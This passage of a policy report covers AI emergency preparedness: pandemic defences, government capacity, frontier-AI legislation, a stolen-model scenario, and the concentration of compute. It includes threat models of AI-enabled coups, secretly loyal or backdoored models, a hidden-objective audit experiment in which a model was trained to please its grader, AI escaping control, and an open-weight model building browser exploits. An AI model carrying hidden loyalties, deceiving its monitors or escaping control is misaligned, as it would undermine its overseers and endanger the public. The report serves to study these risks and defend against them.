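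Governments can prepare in advance. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, permanent clinical-trial networks in major hospitals, and contracts negotiated before an emergency. Moulange is hopeful about vaccines that protect against whole families, such as all influenza viruses or all coronaviruses. Some of these vaccines are in the later stages of human trials, and soldiers and essential workers could take them before any attack. AI may shorten vaccine design further, but design is already the quickest stage.

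Recent American policy has made this harder. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

### How tractable the work is

Todd calls work on wastewater monitoring, protective equipment, air cleaning and vaccines "unusually tractable" and says much of it is still neglected. The main reason to think it tractable is that it can begin without a scientific breakthrough. A filter removes an engineered virus just as it removes a natural one, and cleaner air would also reduce colds and influenza in years without a pandemic. Some of the work is certainly neglected. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop DNA machines.

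The defences face different obstacles and differ in how useful they are against something like anthrax, which can kill many people but does not normally spread from person to person.

| Defence | Main obstacle | Use against an agent that does not spread |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Private buyers, older machines and unfamiliar sequences | Useful if the attacker needs synthetic DNA |
| Wastewater sequencing | Unstable funding and incomplete coverage | Small, since few people may shed it before others fall ill |
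| Respirators | Expiry, fit and willingness to wear them | Useful only if people wear them during the release |
| Cleaner indoor air | Few buildings have it | Useful indoors; ultraviolet light may not stop toxins |
| Rapid vaccines | Testing, manufacturing and acceptance | Useful mainly for people who already have one |

For such an agent, R is already close to zero, and reducing it further saves almost nobody. Saving lives depends on quickly finding and treating the people who were exposed. The United States has a programme for this purpose called BioWatch, with about 600 air samplers in more than 30 areas. It takes 12 to 36 hours to confirm a threat, works mostly outdoors and may miss agents that its tests were not designed to recognise. Better pandemic defences would leave this problem largely unsolved.

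Todd's claim is strongest for respirators. A single government could buy enough reusable ones for its essential workers for about the price of a large hospital, without first persuading landlords, foreign suppliers or the public to change anything. The claim is weaker for indoor air, where the equipment works but millions of building owners have little reason to buy it. Screening falls in between, because most of the market could comply quickly but an attacker needs only one supplier that does not. Funding would solve much of the wastewater problem if it continued between pandemics.

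Whether alignment succeeds makes less difference here than it does to many other conditions. For now, a misaligned AI trying to release a pathogen would still need laboratories and people to make it, and filters would work against the pathogen whether a person or an AI designed it. Moulange disagrees with some people worried about misalignment who think this effort is pointless because a sufficiently capable AI could make many pathogens at once. Several simultaneous pathogens could overwhelm a programme that makes one vaccine at a time, but the same respirator would protect its wearer from all the airborne ones.

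## Giving governments the staff, information and powers to respond

Most of these defences depend on a government acting in time. A stockpile of respirators is useless if officials don't notice the outbreak or nobody has the authority to open the warehouse. For AI emergencies, state capacity has four parts: knowing what AI systems can do, employing people who understand them, having the legal power to act, and acting fast enough.

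A response needs all four parts, so the weakest usually deserves the most attention. Suppose that in an emergency three parts each have a 90% chance of working and the fourth has a 30% chance. If the chances are independent, the response works about 22% of the time. Perfecting one of the strong parts raises this only to 24%, while improving the weak part to 60% raises it to 44%.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would handle three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. Only the first requires misaligned AI, but the same hotline, specialists and drills would help with all three. State capacity is therefore useful whether or not alignment succeeds, at least against AI systems that people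 still have some chance of stopping.

### Knowing what AI can do

Britain is strongest in this area. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025, and the November 2026 Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor.

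AISI's findings can also reach the top of government quickly. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He had been taking advice for some time, so the letter was not the only reason he spoke.

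AISI still depends on companies to give it access. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Burnham "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He told the committee that independent experts might work inside the companies, but this is a principle for international talks and not yet a rule. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe.

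ARI (2026) and other American campaign groups made a similar complaint in a letter to Senate leaders that September. They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do, because disclosure is voluntary. This is too strong for released models, which many outsiders test, but more accurate for unreleased ones, which caused some of that summer's worst incidents.

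Employees can fill part of this gap if they know whom to tell. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, some staff at an AI company believe that its new system threatens national security, but they never warn the government because they don't know which office to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular government interviews with employees, as in nuclear security and aviation, and inspectors who work inside the companies. Interviews are useful because a worried employee doesn't have to contact the government first, which can be risky. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, one of them attributed it to their putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

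### What state laws make companies disclose

Three American states have gone further than either national government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

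New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the trade publication The Paypers. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The publicity might do more harm than the fine to a company worried about its reputation.

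Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can check whether a company follows its published framework.

These laws require companies to tell officials more, but officials still have to act on the reports. A state emergency office that receives a technical account of a model deceiving its monitors needs someone who can judge whether the incident is alarming. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

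### Staff and tools

Governments hire slowly. US agencies took an average of 101 days to fill a post in 2023, and in 2025 the federal personnel office set a target of under 80. A top-secret clearance took about eight months in early 2025. If the two processes run one after the other, a specialist who applies today will start classified work in about 11 months, when the models that made the post necessary may be two generations old.

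Low pay makes this worse. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, and AISI has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, while leading AI companies can pay several times as much. AISI has still recruited well, partly by offering early access to models and more freedom than government bodies usually allow, but most departments can't offer these. About half of the digital and data posts that the British civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled.

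Existing officials could do more if they had strong AI. In late 2024 about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that such savings made staff more productive. Both results concern an older tool for drafting and summarising, so they are weak evidence of how much current models could help an official who must read 500 incident reports overnight.

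Security approval is a bigger obstacle to government use of AI than price. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for the first year. Cloud services used to wait more than a year for one common federal security approval, though the US government said in 2025 that it had cut the wait to about five weeks. That approval does not cover classified work, which would include much of officials' analysis in an AI emergency.

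Britain has similar trouble beyond AISI. *The Scaling State*, a report from the British think tank Re:State, finds that the government publishes digital strategies "like clockwork" but has struggled to turn them into results. It points to how the government handles funding, procurement, accountability and ownership. For instance, a department that has to justify a purchase a year ahead will find it hard to buy a model that came out last month.

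An emergency team also needs models from more than one company. If officials relied on a single model and had to respond to that model deceiving its users, they could not trust its analysis. Having a few staff who have practised doing the work without AI helps too.

### Legal powers and the proposals in Congress

In the United States, the executive has acted ahead of legislation. In October, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the Director of National Intelligence. By early December, the Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Without such a law, a later president could drop the practice, and companies have no settled procedure for challenging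 a decision.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In December, members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government can demand.

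| Proposal | Who tests models | Main power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards; limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | A licence before each release | Announced on 3 December |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal standards | Revised bill, without its original Republican co-lead |

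Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Without the earlier test, a company might spend months using a dangerous, unreleased model to build its successor. CAISI could require companies to keep "meaningful human oversight" of their research, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company whose agents broke into a hospital's computers would have to pay for the damage.

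MONITOR's licences would let the government decide on every model before its release, whereas a power to block a model works only if somebody spots the danger in time. But licensing makes every release wait for the regulator. If a regulator could review two models a month and companies submitted three, the queue would grow by 12 a year. Companies would press for quicker reviews, which would find fewer problems. FRONTIER would be easier to set up, but without binding standards the regulator could enforce fewer requirements on a company before an emergency.

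None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a large change in six months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state AI laws for three years. The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, aimed at uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators wanted federal power to block unsafe models but would still have overridden the states (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Companies reasonably complain about having to meet several sets of rules, but if Congress had suspended the state laws in June, the country would have lost its only mandatory incident reports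 while the federal replacement was still a draft.

The main problem with SAFE is time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only 18 months after enactment. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time. The bill also has to pass first, and unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. Beyer says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the sponsors are still seeking comments on the text. If a new Congress passed it by the end of June 2027, most of it would take effect at the end of 2028.

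Britain has no comparable law on frontier AI. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would increase fines and require operators of essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill does not yet cover government services, although ministers have promised an amendment committing them to review that exclusion.

### Emergency plans

Legal powers are of little use if officials first have to work out who should exercise them. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found that the US government's National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI. They recommended a plan for each major scenario, with agreed "triggers" for activating it, and a permanent AI emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. The Super Intelligence Force could become that unit, but a body that sets deadlines for auditors may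 not be able to manage a sudden crisis.

In Britain, Prime Minister Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Ministers are less likely to ignore a committee that the prime minister runs, so it can settle disputes between departments quickly. However, its job covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks, and the House of Lords has found that Britain's many resilience bodies are poorly connected. The new committee will help only if it also decides which of these bodies leads in an AI emergency.

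In November, an attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not finished. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC that month than in the previous six months combined. Burnham ordered an investigation, a review of lessons for other departments, and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. A national cyber plan was due on 9 December. The response was quick, but most of it consists of learning things after an attack that a drill could have revealed beforehand.

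### A stolen model, hour by hour

Suppose thieves copy an unreleased model from a Californian AI company on a Friday night. The model has no safeguards and is about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. On Saturday the company's security team notices that a large amount of data has left its network.

At first, only the security team, a few executives and their lawyers know. They will probably want to be sure before they tell anyone, because reporting a theft could hurt the company's share price, and a false report would embarrass it. California's SB 53 may not require them to report, because it counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and on Saturday nobody has been hurt. When the law does require a report, the ordinary deadline is 15 days.

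If the company calls the federal government anyway, several agencies each have part of the job. The FBI can investigate the theft, and the intelligence agencies can look for whoever has the model. If CAISI has tested the model, it may know best what the model can do. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can warn hospitals and power companies. The Super Intelligence Force could bring these agencies together, but without a plan they may spend the first day working out who is in charge and who is cleared to see what.

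Most of the new powers under discussion would not stop the thieves from using the stolen model. An emergency order could make the company stop using its own copy, but the stolen copy is the dangerous one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill described in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. That would be valuable if a misaligned model were running on the company's machines, but the company could not use it to shut down a copy held by another country.

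Officials could only warn potential victims, ask cloud companies to look for the model on their machines, and decide whether to give defenders urgent access to the original so that they could find the flaws it would exploit. Each step would help more the earlier it happened. The delays below are invented, but they show where time could be lost.

| Step | Without a plan | With a rehearsed plan |
|---|---|---|
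| Company decides that it has a reportable theft | 48 hours | 6 hours, because it reports a strong suspicion |
| Company tells the government | 72 hours | 1 hour, through a staffed hotline |
| Agencies agree who leads | 24 hours | None, because the plan names the leader |
| Officials assess the model and choose a response | 24 hours | 6 hours, using existing test results |
| Warnings reach hospitals and other operators | 24 hours | 6 hours |
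| Total | 192 hours | 19 hours |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's hardest network took 15.4 hours. A thief running one attack at a time at that speed could finish 12 before the slow warning arrived but only one before the fast warning. With enough chips, the thief could run many at once.

Cutting the legal deadline from 72 hours to 24 would save two of the eight days, but the other steps would still take five. The longest delay would probably come at the beginning, while the company was deciding whether it had anything to report, and no deadline starts until it has decided. Requiring companies to report strong suspicions would fix this but cause false alarms. If one suspicion in ten proved real, officials would investigate nine false alarms for each real incident. They could limit the disruption by first alerting a dozen people and warning hospitals only after checking the evidence.

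Britain would learn of the theft only if somebody chose to report it. The company might tell AISI, and American agencies might tell the NCSC, but if the US government classified information about the theft, officials might need permission to pass on the details. Ministers would probably manage the crisis through COBR, the government's emergency committee, and could make emergency regulations lasting up to 30 days. These could require British organisations to disconnect vulnerable systems, but would not help ministers find a thief abroad. Wasil and colleagues therefore want countries to agree in advance how to tell one another about urgent AI threats.

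### A capable state can also repress

A government that can find a stolen model quickly may also be able to find its critics quickly. Repression, like a coup, has always needed people who could refuse to take part. Investigating the taxes of a million political opponents, at 40 hours each, would take 20,000 officials a full year. Barak warns in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that AI systems doing the same work "would not leak, whistleblow, or resign".

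Existing law gives limited protection because, as Barak points out, the rules restraining governments were not designed for AI that can identify anonymous people, watch a whole population, or make high-stakes decisions about millions of them. The legal power of police to examine public posts, for example, was modest when an officer could read only a few hundred a day.

Fear of AI could lead to more surveillance. In Forethought's governance list, Finnveden considers a future in which almost anyone could cause mass destruction, so governments feel they must monitor everyone. One possible answer is monitoring that detects a single fact, such as whether somebody is building a bomb, and records nothing else. He asks whether citizens could verify that the government was doing no more than it claimed. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a whole society, and without such verification people would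 have to take the government's word.

Barak would also strengthen the people who check the government. He observes that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive, so they may be unable to restrain an executive that "moves at AI speed". He wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models. An auditor could then ask an AI to compare every surveillance request from the past year with the law that is supposed to authorise it. A court clerk could use one to check whether thousands of near-identical applications describe real suspects. Officials could no longer hide wrongdoing by handing over a million pages, because the AI would read them all.

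Another advantage of AI monitors in secret work is that they can read classified files, report only on the questions they are given, and then have their memory erased. Human inspectors remember what they read, which gives agencies a reason to refuse them access. Barak prefers this use of AI monitors to building AI that decides for itself when to resist its government. He does not want an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets on its own judgement, and he thinks a model in a classified facility would have too little information about the outside world to recognise a power grab reliably.

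Under this proposal, an auditor's AI could examine only the records the auditor receives, and a repressive government could withhold them. Whoever writes the monitor's questions could leave out the awkward ones. Newspapers would have better tools but no new right to see documents, and a court that discovers abuse would still need the executive to obey its ruling. Barak also assumes that today's models do not secretly work together against their users. If they began to, the overseers' AI might conceal the same things as the government's.

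The proposal therefore works best where legislatures and courts already have real authority but lack the time to use it. In those countries, it could change whether a stronger state is worth having. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reform is worth 2 if the government remains accountable and −6 if it becomes repressive. The reform does good on average only if the chance of accountability is above 75%. If better oversight halved the harm, so that repression counted as −3, the chance would only need to be above 60%.

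The objection also applies to some reforms much more than others. A would-be autocrat would gain very little from a hotline, a rehearsed plan for a stolen model or a larger testing institute, but a great deal from access to everyone's conversations with AI or a broad power to decide who may use the best models. The last two powers need narrow purposes, expiry dates and a judge's approval from the start, because a government that has begun to abuse them is unlikely to add these limits later. Outsiders who want to help governments that already repress their people to prepare should confine themselves to measures like the first three. Deliberate attempts to seize power with AI also depend on who controls the computing power.

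### Which reforms take months and which take years

The estimates below are rough and assume that somebody senior wants the reform to happen.

| Reform | Lead time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed hotline, named leader and agreed triggers | One to three months | Getting agencies to accept one leader |
| First drill for a stolen model | Three to six months | Writing the scenario and bringing in companies |
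| Strong AI for emergency staff | Two to twelve months | Security approval, especially for classified work |
| More specialists with clearance | About a year | Recruitment and vetting |
| AI for auditors, courts and legislatures | Months for a trial, years for routine use | Separate budgets, confidentiality and training |
| Government evaluators inside every frontier company | About two years | Passing a law, then SAFE's 18-month delay |
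| Surveillance law written for AI | Several years | Political disagreement and court challenges |

The steps in the first two rows need no new law and little money, so neither country has a good reason to wait for its legislature. Taking them would also show what the law should contain. For example, officials running a drill based on the stolen model would learn within a day that a duty to report only after someone is injured takes effect too late.

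Governments can start some of the work on the slower reforms before a bill passes. SAFE's 18-month delay is partly reasonable, because a regulator with no trained evaluators could not test anything on its first day. Hiring and vetting alone take about 11 months, so if CAISI began recruiting only when the law passed, it would have about seven months left to train its evaluators, write standards and arrange access to the companies. If it recruited and vetted evaluators while Congress was debating the bill, Congress could safely shorten the delay. The companies could voluntarily give the evaluators access during that time, much as AISI already works in Britain, and the evaluators would learn which records they need the legal power to demand.

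## Limiting the concentration of computing power

Governments can plan to put evaluators inside every frontier AI company only because there are so few of them. The small number also makes each company powerful, and whoever controls one could become too strong for the evaluators' government to restrain. A good policy on computing power would keep AI easy to oversee without letting any person, company or country control most of that power.

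Concentration can arise in who makes AI chips, who owns them, who uses them to train frontier models (the most capable models of the time), and who has access to the finished models. A company can be strong in one of these and weak in another. For example, OpenAI probably used more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025 but owned very little of it.

### Who makes, owns and uses the chips

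Chipmaking has the fewest participants. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* attributes more than 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia designs these chips but depends on other companies to make them, mostly in Taiwan. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* lists two further bottlenecks: only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the South Korean company SK Hynix supplies most of Nvidia's high-bandwidth memory.

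The best public estimates of who owns AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research institute. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI converts each chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed, and by this measure Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad.

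Epoch AI also uses customs records to estimate where the chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. For the first half of 2026 alone, Epoch AI estimates the American share at 78%. China's 10% is higher than its 5% partly because the 10% counts chips located in China, while the 5% counts chips with Chinese owners.

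The largest owners are also spending the most on new capacity. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' October forecasts of their 2026 capital spending: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, though some will pay for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. In the third quarter the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Developers that rent their chips also need sums that few newcomers could raise. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

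Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers use for training, research and serving customers. The final column is calculated from its central estimates.

| Developer | Compute used in December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five developers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
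| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. These figures are also a year old, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months.

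The five developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest runs systems that select advertisements and videos, or serves the cloud companies' other customers. An owner or a government could redirect some of it at short notice. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) estimates that pooling different companies' chips would quickly give the biggest training runs about three times as much compute.

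Nobody publishes comparable figures for access to the best models. Anthropic chose about 50 organisations to get early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. While a company keeps a new model for internal use, its staff may be the only people with access to AI of that strength.

### An index of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny companies scores close to zero. If five companies have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, the index is

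30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 2,250

If the two largest merge, it becomes

55² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 3,750

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The index is about 2,220 counting only the five developers in the table, and somewhat lower if Chinese and smaller developers are included.

This index covers one market at a time, so an industry can get a reassuring score despite a serious bottleneck. For example, ten data-centre companies with 10% of the market each would score only 1,000. If all ten need chips printed on ASML's machines, an export ban on ASML could stop all of them from expanding. ASML's own market scores 10,000, but an analyst would learn this only by examining that market separately.

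*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, so there are many places to look for concentration. Market shares alone don't measure how long a customer would need to replace a lost supplier. Tracing where each country's chips come from is more informative. Epoch AI did this with tables of trade between industries and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

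Another limitation is that rivals may answer to the same authority. The national shares of compute, 72% and 10%, give an index of at least 5,284, more than twice the figure for the five developers. All five are American, so a president with enough legal or informal power over them could turn a competitive industry into something close to a single organisation. Rivals also depend on one another. For example, Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google, whose DeepMind division competes with it.

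### How compute could become political power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examine how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. They identify three dangers: leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to institutions, someone could build secret loyalties into the systems, and a small group could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup.

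AI that is openly loyal to a leader removes the need for soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. Their possible refusal is the check that Finnveden had described a year earlier. The amount of compute available limits how many of these people the leader can replace. Suppose one H100 can run one AI worker around the clock, or 168 hours a week, which is about as much as four full-time employees work. At that rate, the compute Anthropic used in December 2025 could do the work of about 5 million people, more than twice the civilian workforce of the US federal government. The one-worker assumption is invented, and a company that diverted all its chips this way would have none left for its customers, but the estimate gives some idea of why large amounts of compute could matter to a would-be autocrat.

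An engineer or executive could make an AI model secretly loyal to a particular person by tampering with its training, so that it behaves normally until that person needs its help. The company might then sell the model to the army, whose tests fail to detect the loyalty. If the company also used the model to train its successor, the successor could inherit the loyalty. By the time anyone attempted a coup, several generations of AI in many institutions might share it, even though only one or two people had ever known about it.

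Auditors have a reasonable chance of finding a model's hidden aims if they have enough access. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team could only question the model, and failed. The hidden objective was to please the system that graded the model's answers, which is much less sinister than loyalty to a plotter. A plotter would also have more reason to hide the evidence, so the experiment is encouraging but does not settle whether audits would work.

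A group that keeps the strongest model to itself can use it, without any tampering, to plan, hack its opponents' communications or design weapons, while everyone else's defences rely on weaker models. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months. The head of an AI company could gain a lead of that size by keeping a new model secret for six months.

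A company executive who plotted a coup alone would face large practical obstacles, because data centres stand in known places and need constant electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips from companies that could cut them off. But a head of government could order the electricity companies and chip owners to cooperate. The most plausible danger is therefore a political leader who already has some legal authority and gains the help, willing or not, of one or two AI companies. No one has attempted such a coup, and armies still depend on people for most of their work, so there is time to build safeguards before they are needed.

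### The advantages of a few large owners

A government can monitor a few sites much more easily than many. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, have or will have capacity equal to about 27% of the AI compute now in use. Only three are in China. Inspectors could visit 60 sites regularly. Compute elsewhere is harder to monitor, but training a frontier model requires a great many chips working together, so the large sites are the most important to inspect.

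A slowdown is also easier to agree on with fewer participants. Suppose each company has an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise to slow down. The chance that all of them keep it is 59% with five companies, but only 12% with 20. Each additional company that holds a dangerous model also gives thieves another place to steal it from.

Forethought favours a large lead as one way to slow an intelligence explosion, but warns that a single very powerful leader would make an autocratic outcome more likely. It prefers a leader whose power stays divided: a country with several AI companies, a coalition of democracies that balance one another, or a project run by many countries.

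A joint project could begin under temporary agreements and negotiate permanent ones later. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began this way in the 1960s, under explicitly temporary agreements. Members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A joint project would need much shorter deadlines, because nine years would be far too long to leave the control of superintelligence unsettled.

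Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment that provides the best recent evidence of the danger of wide access. Epoch AI researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and it worked out what each one repaired. Without human help, the model then built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. It did this for six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed on Google's Chrome, and the researchers ran the tests on isolated machines, but any criminal can download the model and try the same approach. The developer cannot cut off someone who has downloaded the model, whereas a company that offers access through its own servers can suspend a user's account.

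Spreading such abilities widely could even make some coups easier. If a dozen people with a downloaded model can shut down a capital's phones and power, they need fewer allies to create enough confusion that the government might fall.

Spreading compute can do good if alignment succeeds and harm if it fails. This trade-off is less severe for policies that spread decision-making authority without increasing the number of places that hold dangerous models. For example, ten institutions can share authority over a model that runs in one well-guarded data centre. This limits the power of any one leader if AI is aligned, and still lets people switch the model off if it is not.

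### Comparing the policies

The times in this table are rough and start when someone decides to act.

| Policy | Whose control it limits | Effect on oversight | Time to first effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal checks in AI companies | Executives and engineers | Helps, if outsiders can verify the checks | Weeks to months |
| Duties to offer access | Developers and cloud companies | Helps, if customers pass checks | Months by contract, one to two years by law |
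| Open-weight release | Developers | Nobody can monitor or recall copies | Immediate |
| Competition law | Dominant companies | More developers to inspect | Up to two years for a merger, five or more for a break-up |
| Public compute | Developers, but only slightly | Helps auditors and researchers | About two years |
| Capacity in middle powers | The leading country | More governments have to agree | One to three years for data centres, four or more for chip plants |

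#### Internal checks and several suppliers

Internal checks are the quickest way to make a coup harder without spreading dangerous abilities. Forethought recommends requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, testing it thoroughly, and securing it so that even senior executives have only limited access. A company could, for example, require three people from different departments to approve any change to how a model is trained, and keep records that none of them can erase. These rules would greatly hinder a dishonest executive with little inconvenience to an honest company.

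Companies can also weaken these rules when it suits them, so it matters who can overrule the people in charge. *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* (Linford, 2026) describes how the plan for Anthropic's stock market listing gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of ordinary shareholder votes through one share. This protects the founders from investors who might want faster growth and less caution, but it also prevents those investors from removing them. Anthropic created a separate trust, whose members own no shares in the company, to choose most of the company's directors. The trust is a useful check if its trustees are well informed and willing to use their power, but outside auditors with access to the model's weights would be a stronger one.

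Armies and ministries can also buy AI from more than one company, as Forethought suggests for military AI. Suppose each supplier's model has an independent 5% chance of containing a secret loyalty. If an army relies on one supplier, there is a 5% chance that all its AI is compromised. With three suppliers, that chance falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one model has a secret loyalty rises to about 14%. That increase matters because plotters have sometimes needed only a few battalions to seize a capital. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the uncompromised systems can detect and stop the compromised one, so the army has to let them monitor one another and practise responding.

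#### Access to models

A legal duty to offer access would directly address companies' exclusive access to new models. For instance, the law could require a company that uses a new model internally for more than a month to make it available to government evaluators, approved safety researchers, and the legislatures and courts that need strong AI to keep up with the executive. Ordinary customers would get access next if the model passed its safety tests. Requiring immediate public release would be worse, because defenders would lose the time they need to repair flaws.

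Cloud companies could have similar duties towards the developers who rent their chips. Without such duties, Google could in principle put pressure on Anthropic by withholding compute. The European Union's Data Act already requires cloud companies to make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor. Switching is less useful when every competitor has already rented out its chips, so a developer would also need notice before losing its compute. Governments and large customers can write such terms into new contracts within months, before any legislature acts.

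Releasing a model's weights distributes access much more completely. Users can run the model without anyone's permission, keep using it if the developer changes its policy, and examine the weights for hidden aims. Because open-weight models trail the best ones by only months at cyber tasks, they also limit how long exclusive access can last.

Open weights don't distribute compute, however. If a model needs eight chips to run one copy, a newspaper with eight chips can run a single copy, while a company with a million can run 125,000. Open weights therefore give everyone a model of equal quality but leave large owners of chips with far more AI labour. The benefit is partial, and nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous or misaligned.

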